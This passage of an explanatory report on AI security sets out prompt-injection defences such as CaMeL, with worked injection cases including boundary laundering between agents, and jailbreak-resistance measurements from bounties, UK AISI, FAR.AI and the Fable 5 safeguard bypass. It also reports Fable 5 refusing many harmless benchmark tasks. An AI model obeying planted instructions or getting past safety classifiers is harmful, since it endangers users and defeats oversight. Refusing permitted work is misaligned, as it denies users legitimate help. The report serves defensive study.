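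| Step | What happens | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find Mia's latest email | The interpreter calls the email tool and stores the text | Source: Mia's email. Readers: Mia and the manager |
| Extract the address | The quarantined model reads the text and returns an address | Source: Mia's email |
| Fetch the catalogue | The interpreter calls the file tool | Source: the shop's files. Readers: anyone |
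| Send the catalogue to the address | The interpreter checks the policy, then calls the email tool | None |

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains that the labels, called capabilities, record where each value came from and who may read it. They follow a value through the program, so in the last step the address is still labelled as coming from an email. Before each action, the interpreter passes the action, its inputs and their labels to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". Here the policy allows the email to be sent because anyone may read the catalogue.

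Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in Mia's email to send the shop's accounts to a stranger. The quarantined model may be completely fooled, but it can only return a value to the program. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and the plan contains no step that sends the accounts. Even searching through millions of wordings doesn't help the attacker, because none of them reaches the model that chooses the steps.

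### What an attacker can still do

The attacker could instead make the quarantined model return the stranger's address in place of Mia's. Every step of the plan would still run as intended, but the catalogue would go to the wrong person. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not necessarily the data those actions use.

The policy has to deal with this. If the manager had asked the assistant to send the accounts, the policy could block the email because the stranger isn't listed as someone who may read them. It would block an email to Mia too, if nobody had listed her. A policy that blocked sending to any address taken from an email would be safer, but it would block the manager's harmless request for the catalogue.

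False content passes through unless a later action triggers a check. If the manager asks for a summary of this week's reviews, one review can make the quarantined model report that customers hated a novel they liked. The assistant takes no forbidden action, but the manager may cancel an order because of the summary.

An attacker can also influence which part of a plan runs. For example, a plan might have the assistant issue a refund if an email reports a damaged book and send a polite reply otherwise. Anyone can then get a refund by claiming that a book arrived damaged. Researchers call this branch steering. CaMeL permits it because the attacker only chooses between actions already in the manager's plan.

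### Attack rates and unfinished tasks

According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests have confirmed the security result more clearly than the claim about task completion.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt AgentDojo for teams of agents. One agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. The researchers gave each agent its own copy of CaMeL, with no policies, and ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks on each of five models. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, also worked on the study.

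| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 completed half as many tasks as it did without it, and GPT-5.5 completed about a sixth fewer. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated this well-known test with attacks. On the 45 tasks left after the researchers excluded refusals, CaMeL lowered Fable 5's completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

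Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models handle CaMeL's restrictions better. The trend is plausible but uneven. On a second benchmark, with 112 tasks about industrial equipment, Fable 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 without CaMeL (88.4% versus 87.5%) but much lower with it (67.0% versus 82.1%).

Most of the failures came from having to write the whole plan in advance. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs a second one, and fetch it. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model has already included a step for it in the plan. Sometimes a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the plan continued without accounting for the change. The privileged model also has to write the plan before it sees any tool output, so the researchers had to add each tool's output format to the tool descriptions.

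These losses occurred without any policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. To pay a bill, an assistant needs an account number from a document that somebody else wrote, so a rule strict enough to stop fraudulent payments may also stop genuine ones.

### Two zeros that mean different things

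GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the table even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks and the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues had found successful injections against every frontier model it tested. A better attack could succeed against GPT-5.5. Even for the attacks tested, 949 failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

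CaMeL's protection rests mainly on an argument about which model sees which text. For a single agent, the argument covers every wording of an injection, including untried ones, and doesn't depend on how easily the models are misled. The benchmark is therefore mostly useful for finding mistakes in the software or in the argument's assumptions. No such argument supports the improvements measured for rotation and role vectors, so those results apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

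The argument covers only actions outside the plan, so it is narrower than the word "zero" may suggest. A benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it reaches one of the goals its designers wrote down, and those goals might not include a misleading summary or an undeserved refund.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If a user pastes a whole web page into the request, the page goes to the privileged model, and instructions are no longer kept apart from data.

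### Teams of agents break the guarantee

The 0.4% and 0.5% in the table come from a related mistake between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. A user asked the first agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie over a messaging service. The second agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email those details to an outsider.

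Neither of these agents changed its plan, because their privileged models never saw the database's contents. The first agent then wrote a message asking the third agent to send the summary, and included the summary in it. The third agent treated this message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction as part of the request and added an email to the outsider. Each copy of CaMeL had worked correctly, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

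The researchers call this boundary laundering, and every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. They also prove that in any team of at least two agents with a tool that returns untrusted text, there is a request that leads one agent to read the text and put it in an instruction to an agent. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps, such as reading something and then passing it on.

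Separate copies of CaMeL still stop attacks that need to change the plan of the agent that first reads the injection. An earlier attack had used public data to trick a database agent into opening a private database. When a version of that attack was tried against separate copies of CaMeL, none of five attempts succeeded. Five attempts are very few, but the argument about which components read which data supports the same conclusion.

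The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries values, which keep their labels and stay hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. In the example, the third agent would receive a fixed instruction to send "the provided summary" to Julie, along with a hidden value containing the summary.

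Multi-CaMeL stopped all 949 attacks on each of the five models, but it reduced the share of tasks completed from 73.2% to 66.0% on GPT-5.5 and from 42.3% to 26.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini completed over a third fewer tasks than it did with separate copies of CaMeL, although the researchers describe the extra loss as generally modest. Its measured attack rate fell by 0.4 points. That comparison probably understates the benefit of Multi-CaMeL because, unlike the attack on Julie's summary, the benchmark's fixed attacks were not designed to cross between agents.

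### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL's policies can fail if the labels they check are wrong, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to escape those labels. One works because the interpreter marks a variable as secret only when a line that depends on a secret changes it, though a line that doesn't run can reveal just as much. Suppose a program starts with a flag that reads "rich" and removes it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that removes the flag never runs, so the flag keeps its public label and a later step can email its value to anyone.

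Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. An outsider who controls only an email can't write such a program, since the privileged model writes it from the user's request. The leak can therefore occur only if that program happens to contain the pattern, which makes it less alarming, but it is still a gap in the guarantee. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter, so it has the same flaw.

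The other leak is outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a plan, the program around CaMeL tries again, and nothing tracks what the block reveals. If the policy's decision depends on a secret, each attempt can disclose one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers are enough to identify a balance of up to about a million pounds. The version of multi-CaMeL that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak.

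Garby and colleagues responded by designing a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved that changing an input that an observer isn't supposed to learn about can't change the probabilities of what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers all programs in the language, including those a language model writes while the system runs, and a proof-checking program has verified it. A developer can make exceptions, but only with an explicit command that an auditor can find.

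Their test agent completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs where they were tried. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the system enforces the labels and exceptions a developer has chosen, but not that those choices prevent every kind of harm.

### What it takes to use these designs

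Only someone who can change a model's weights and input layer can add a rotation or role vectors, so a company that rents a hosted model would have to wait for the provider to do it. The application must also know the role of every piece of text in advance. Zverev and colleagues limited their study to single exchanges because roles are less clear in a long conversation.

CaMeL works around an unmodified model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines the system from a company's point of view, counts this as an advantage because a company can use CaMeL with a model whose internals it can't see. Instead of changing the model, someone has to describe each tool's output, decide who may read what, and write policies that stop fraud without blocking legitimate business. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python for writing plans, because the language's flexible rules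 make a plan hard to check before running it.

*CaMeLoT* addresses that last problem by adding temporal logic, a formal language for stating rules about the order of events. CaMeL applies its own policies to one action at a time as the plan runs. A rule in temporal logic can require a manager's approval before any refund, or require that every payment eventually produce a receipt, and software can check a plan against the rule before the plan runs.

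*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The guarantee holds for these agents only if the quarantined model has no control over which actions run. This condition is hard to meet because the right place to click often depends on what the page shows.

How well CaMeL would suit the bookshop depends largely on how predictable the work is. Sending catalogues and answering questions about orders follow steps that a model can write down beforehand, so the assistant might complete nearly as many of these tasks with CaMeL as without it. An assistant that reads publishers' websites and decides what to investigate next can't plan its steps in advance. The shop could still let it read freely and give the power to send, pay or delete only to a separate system with a fixed plan, as long as a person reads the assistant's findings before they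 become instructions.

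## Classifiers tested by paid attackers and by attack budget

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it can't stop a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. Leading providers defend against jailbreaks by combining refusal training with safeguard classifiers. Nobody has proved that these classifiers block every harmful exchange, and skilled testers usually get past them eventually. Companies and outside testers have therefore begun to measure how many queries, hours or dollars a successful attack takes.

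If each attempt costs c and has a probability p of producing a working jailbreak, an attacker who keeps trying until one works will spend c/p on average. At $0.05 per attempt and one success in 100,000, that comes to $5,000. A provider can raise this figure by lowering the success rate or by making attempts more expensive, for example by banning accounts that keep triggering its safeguards.

Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, because serious misuse takes many steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a model gives meaningful help with a cyberattack only over dozens to hundreds of exchanges. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time would get through 50 exchanges without a refusal about 0.5% of the time. The attacker can retry after a refusal, but that takes time and may draw attention to the account. However, once someone finds a reliable universal jailbreak,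 others can reuse it for almost nothing until the provider blocks it.

### What the 2025 classifiers missed

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about content. In the original system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's response without access to the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real customers' queries.

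Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that attackers could exploit this separation. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it, and have the model reassemble it. The attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the answer made no sense without the request. The bookshop customer's code, in which "rain" means the gardener is the murderer, works this way.

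Such disguises can make a model less capable. The researchers tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. Based on this gap, the researchers warned that attackers could probably find disguises that do less damage.

### Checking the response together with the request

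To close this gap, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of tokens together with the whole conversation as the model generates its response. It therefore has access to any code the user explains, unlike the filter in Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility result.

The change needed no new training method, because Anthropic's existing type of input classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges. Running it took 50% more compute than running the old pair, whose output classifier was a smaller model.

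Anthropic tested both systems by paying outsiders to attack them. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to get detailed answers to all of them with one method. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if at least six of the eight answers scored at least half as well as those from the model without safeguards.

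Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions at the required level, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

### Running the expensive check less often

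The next change, a two-stage cascade, was meant to reduce compute. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can have a high false-alarm rate because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In Anthropic's version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger second one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages would therefore use about 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on every exchange, with over three quarters of that going to the first stage. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

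Participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, after an average of 33 hours. None of these attacks got detailed answers to all eight questions. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty therefore measured what its participants could do in the time they spent, not what attackers with more skill or better tools could do.

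### Probes inside the model

Since the first stage used most of the cascade's compute, Cunningham and colleagues looked for one that needed less. A model already computes activations, the internal vectors in each layer, as it generates text. A linear probe multiplies every number in these vectors by a learned weight and sums the results into one score, z. The function σ from SecAlign's loss turns z into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

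For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it, because the labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe has to judge each exchange as it unfolds. Suppose the bookshop's assistant begins with a harmless description of a novel's setting and then names the murderer. The whole exchange is labeled "harmful", so ordinary training would push the probe to flag the harmless description.

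The researchers avoided this by weighting each position in the text by e^z, divided by the sum of e^z over all positions. If the scores at three positions are −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. With equal weights, the average loss for a harmful exchange would be about 1.73, mostly because of the two harmless positions. With these weights it is about 0.03, so training leaves the probe's scores for the opening almost unchanged. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any position where the probe wrongly gives a high score. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token couldn't cause a whole response to be flagged.

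The researchers ran a static test of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier human attacks. When the probe used activations from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, which almost matched the result for a separate classifier built on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same exchanges they reported results on, though equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifier did.

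In the final system, the probe checks all exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision then depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Because the probe uses the model's internals, Ball and colleagues' proof about fast filters doesn't cover this design.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level.

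### How much the bounty results can support

The table sets the running cost of the old design at 100. Refusals are the share of real customers' queries that each system blocked.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Queries per vulnerability | Running cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
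| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the exchange classifier were as easy to break as the old design, and the 15 vulnerabilities in the two campaigns were spread at random among the queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The evidence is better for the newer systems as a group, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A result that favourable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This calculation treats every discovery as independent, although one participant may turn a single idea into several successful attacks.

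The campaigns also differed in ways that could have changed the results. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Opus 4 and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. For the two later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. The samples and guides improved submissions, so they probably made the later systems look weaker. The new questions could have made those systems look either weaker or stronger.

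A bounty also attracts only people who find it worth their time. If the one high-risk find on the final system had earned the full $35,000, rewards for such finds would have averaged about $20 per hour of testing, so attackers with well-paid skills may have stayed away. The paper doesn't say whether the outside experts who broke the cascade also tried to break the final system.

The savings in computing are much clearer than the gains in robustness. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but Anthropic's newer implementation of the old design refused only 0.073% of queries. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused slightly less than the final system. These figures also include harmful requests that a system was right to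 block, so they aren't false positive rates.

The researchers also warn, based on the project, that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. If a bug stops an exchange from reaching the classifier, the classifier can't flag it, however accurate it is.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has its own experts attack the safeguards of leading models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), UK AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. In February 2026, it introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

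Since every system fails, the Institute compares how long its experts need to jailbreak each one. The report describes tests on two unnamed systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the second.

That ratio compares two kinds of work. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes leave out the time someone else spent inventing it. The second system required a new attack. If its inventor published that attack and the provider did nothing, the next person might also need only minutes. The comparison shows that the second system resisted the public attacks the expert knew, but not that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder.

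Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and gives further comparisons.

| What differs | Slower to break | Faster to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, two systems six months apart | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Type of request, same model | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
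| Provider, recent models | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

A novice would probably need far longer than an expert in every row. The times also come from one team. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so a model that took 7 hours in 2025 might take less now.

The Institute also tested the idea that more capable models resist attacks better because they understand what the attacker is doing. It compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that the trend was positive but far too weak to account for a 40-fold change.

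These competition results concern attacks on AI agents and don't include the timed tests. The comparison between types of request is stronger evidence on this point because it involves a single model, which has the same general ability whatever the request. Yet the experts needed about 30 times as long for biological misuse. UK AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort a company puts into particular safeguards. It adds that some kinds of misuse are easier to defend against because they resemble fewer legitimate requests.

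In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 showed a similar imbalance, catching 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases.

### Dollars to a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a dollar-based comparison of four leading models. The team began with 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work badly because providers patch those, so they wrote new versions that exploited the same weaknesses.

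The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an expert assembled another 500 from techniques that seemed promising. They ran these fixed attacks on each model in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

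| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The first two costs roughly follow the formula c/p. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks were universal, so an attacker would expect to test about 16 to find one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% were universal, so the expected number was about 56. Both published costs come to between $3 and $6 per attack tested, although the researchers' full calculation also corrects for nearly identical attacks.

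The $14,000 figure, by contrast, is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of such attacks that do work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker would then expect to test at least 330 or so to find one that works. A larger study that also found none would have reported a higher figure. The real cost could be just above $14,000, or random search with these techniques might never succeed.

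FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts attacks that are universal in just one area, and the attacks found at random tended to work in only one. The estimated cost for cyberattacks alone was $24.

These figures leave out the cost of building software to combine techniques, because they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's. But expertise makes the search much cheaper. An expert's choices raised the share of universal attacks on Grok 4.5 from 6.3% to 77%, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model. The expert-guided attacks succeeded mostly in the same areas as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently without finding new kinds.

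Timm and colleagues also tested some earlier versions and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. The Institute's tests also showed progress in biology that didn't extend to other kinds of misuse.

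The zeros for Fable 5 are consistent with Franco's finding that tree search succeeded on about 5% of attempts against that model. A rewording that tree search finds for one request may not work on any other, whereas FAR.AI required a single attack to work on more than three quarters of an area's requests. In addition, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, after Anthropic had added a classifier in June.

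FAR.AI argues that a strong safeguard on one model achieves little if an attacker can switch to another. Someone who meets a refusal from Fable 5 can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead. This argument is convincing when both models can give the help the attacker wants. When only the most capable model can, the cost depends on that model's safeguards. UK AISI argues for protecting such models even imperfectly, because keeping harmful uses of a new capability expensive can give governments and companies time to prepare before cheaper models offer it too.

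### Opposite results for the same models

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of their tests on it. The experts often needed only hours, and some of the jailbreaks worked through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public cybersecurity benchmarks, whereas Anthropic had measured a loss of ability when requests were disguised. OpenAI was describing AISI's work secondhand, but it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

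The tests differed in several ways at once.

| | Anthropic's bounty | FAR.AI | UK AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Paid outsiders | 1,500 prepared attacks | Expert staff |
| Adapting to the system's reactions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inside information | None beyond sample questions and scoring guides | None used during the attacks | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier verdicts |
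| Standard for success | At least 6 of 8 questions, with half the score of an unguarded model | Over 75% of requests in at least one area | Universal in the cyber domain, with no published percentage |

The Institute's experts probably needed far fewer hours than an equally skilled outsider would, because they had inside information. An ordinary attacker learns only that the system blocked a response, while these experts could check which rule it had applied and how close they had come. OpenAI says that similar access let its private testers probe weak points far more systematically than the ordinary product would have allowed. An outsider also risks losing an account with each suspicious query.

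Attackers' skill and freedom to adapt matter at least as much. FAR.AI deliberately left attacks that search against a live target out of its standard, and planned to add them in later versions. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard isn't meant to be the hardest possible test. FAR.AI treats failure as proof that a model lacks defences its competitors already use, but says that passing doesn't show that a model is secure. The Institute's experts, by contrast, could study each refusal and try something else, as adaptive attackers had done against earlier defences.

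The standard for success explains less, as the results for GPT-5.5 show. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for that model, yet OpenAI reports that UK AISI had earlier developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. That jailbreak would easily clear FAR.AI's 75% threshold, unless FAR.AI's requests were much harder. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, which may have blocked the attack before FAR.AI's tests in July. A configuration error prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

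An attack budget is hard to express in a single unit, as OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 shows. The company spent more than 700,000 processor hours on this automated search. At an illustrative $1 per hour, that would cost $700,000, or 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. With the safeguards active, the best attack it found completed 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. By contrast, the Institute's experts, who had inside information, found universal jailbreaks in hours.

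After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, a replay of its own best attack had a success rate of zero, down from 10.0%. The Institute's tests are better evidence about new attacks, because its experts attacked again after OpenAI had responded to their earlier findings, and they succeeded each time. By the launch in July 2026, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks the experts had reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

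## Patches in deployed systems and in models that cannot be patched

OpenAI responded to those reports with a series of patches, which are changes to a deployed system that block a reported attack. A provider can patch a hosted model quickly because every request passes through computers it controls. A developer who releases a model's weights for download gives up that control, so any lasting protection has to be built into the weights before release.

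### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that relied on the overlap between security work and ordinary programming. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so routine maintenance can reveal some of the same information as a security review. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

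According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which draws on several American news reports, Amazon took its concerns to senior US officials on 11 June. The officials then spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. On the evening of 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

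Over the next two weeks, Anthropic studied the finding with Amazon and the government, and trained a new safeguard classifier. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### What the patch blocks

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, the company says, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

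The 99% applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions of that technique it tried, or whether anyone searched for new attacks on the retrained classifier.

An attacker could still repeat the reported technique until one attempt got through. But the blocked requests would leave an easily noticed record, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

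There is little outside evidence on related techniques. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers consider both versions extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, but it tested only the patched system, so its result can't show what the patch added. Measuring that would require testing the system with and without the new classifier, searching each time for new attacks that exploit the same overlap between repair and security work.

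Anthropic gives no figure for the patch's extra false positives in routine coding and debugging. Some increase was likely because the reported technique closely resembled ordinary debugging. Its guide to the classifiers lists debugging and fixing known flaws among the benign uses the classifiers aren't meant to block.

### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Anthropic called the finding minor from the start. Its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the demonstration identified a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. In it, Anthropic also objects that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

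Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, says she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the ban. Techzine reports her view that no jailbreak took place, because finding, fixing and testing flaws is what defenders do every day. She and more than a hundred other security leaders asked the government to reverse the ban. She argued that it hurt defenders more than attackers, who could turn to open-weight and Chinese models that it didn't cover.

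The government's reasons are harder to assess. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the method, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report weren't dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique isn't dangerous, because the outputs depend on which software the researchers chose to examine. A technique that gets requests about easy vulnerabilities past a classifier might also work for difficult ones, where Fable 5 could outperform other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe trying the technique on harder targets.

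Moussouris and Anthropic disagree partly about words. Anthropic says the classifiers were supposed to block this behaviour as part of their safety margin, even though it was probably harmless. The researchers did bypass a safeguard in that sense, but the result could still have been routine defensive work.

### A proposed severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates cybersecurity jailbreaks. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures.

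| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find | Already public |

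The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, so a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone patching it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have received a serious rating. One that led a model to find it today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

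When capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding gets a rating of CJS-0. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would probably get that rating. The rule makes sense for outputs that anyone can get elsewhere, but it makes the result depend heavily on which tasks an assessor tries. An assessor who tried only easy targets could stop at zero without considering the technique's breadth.

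### Making a safeguard less strict

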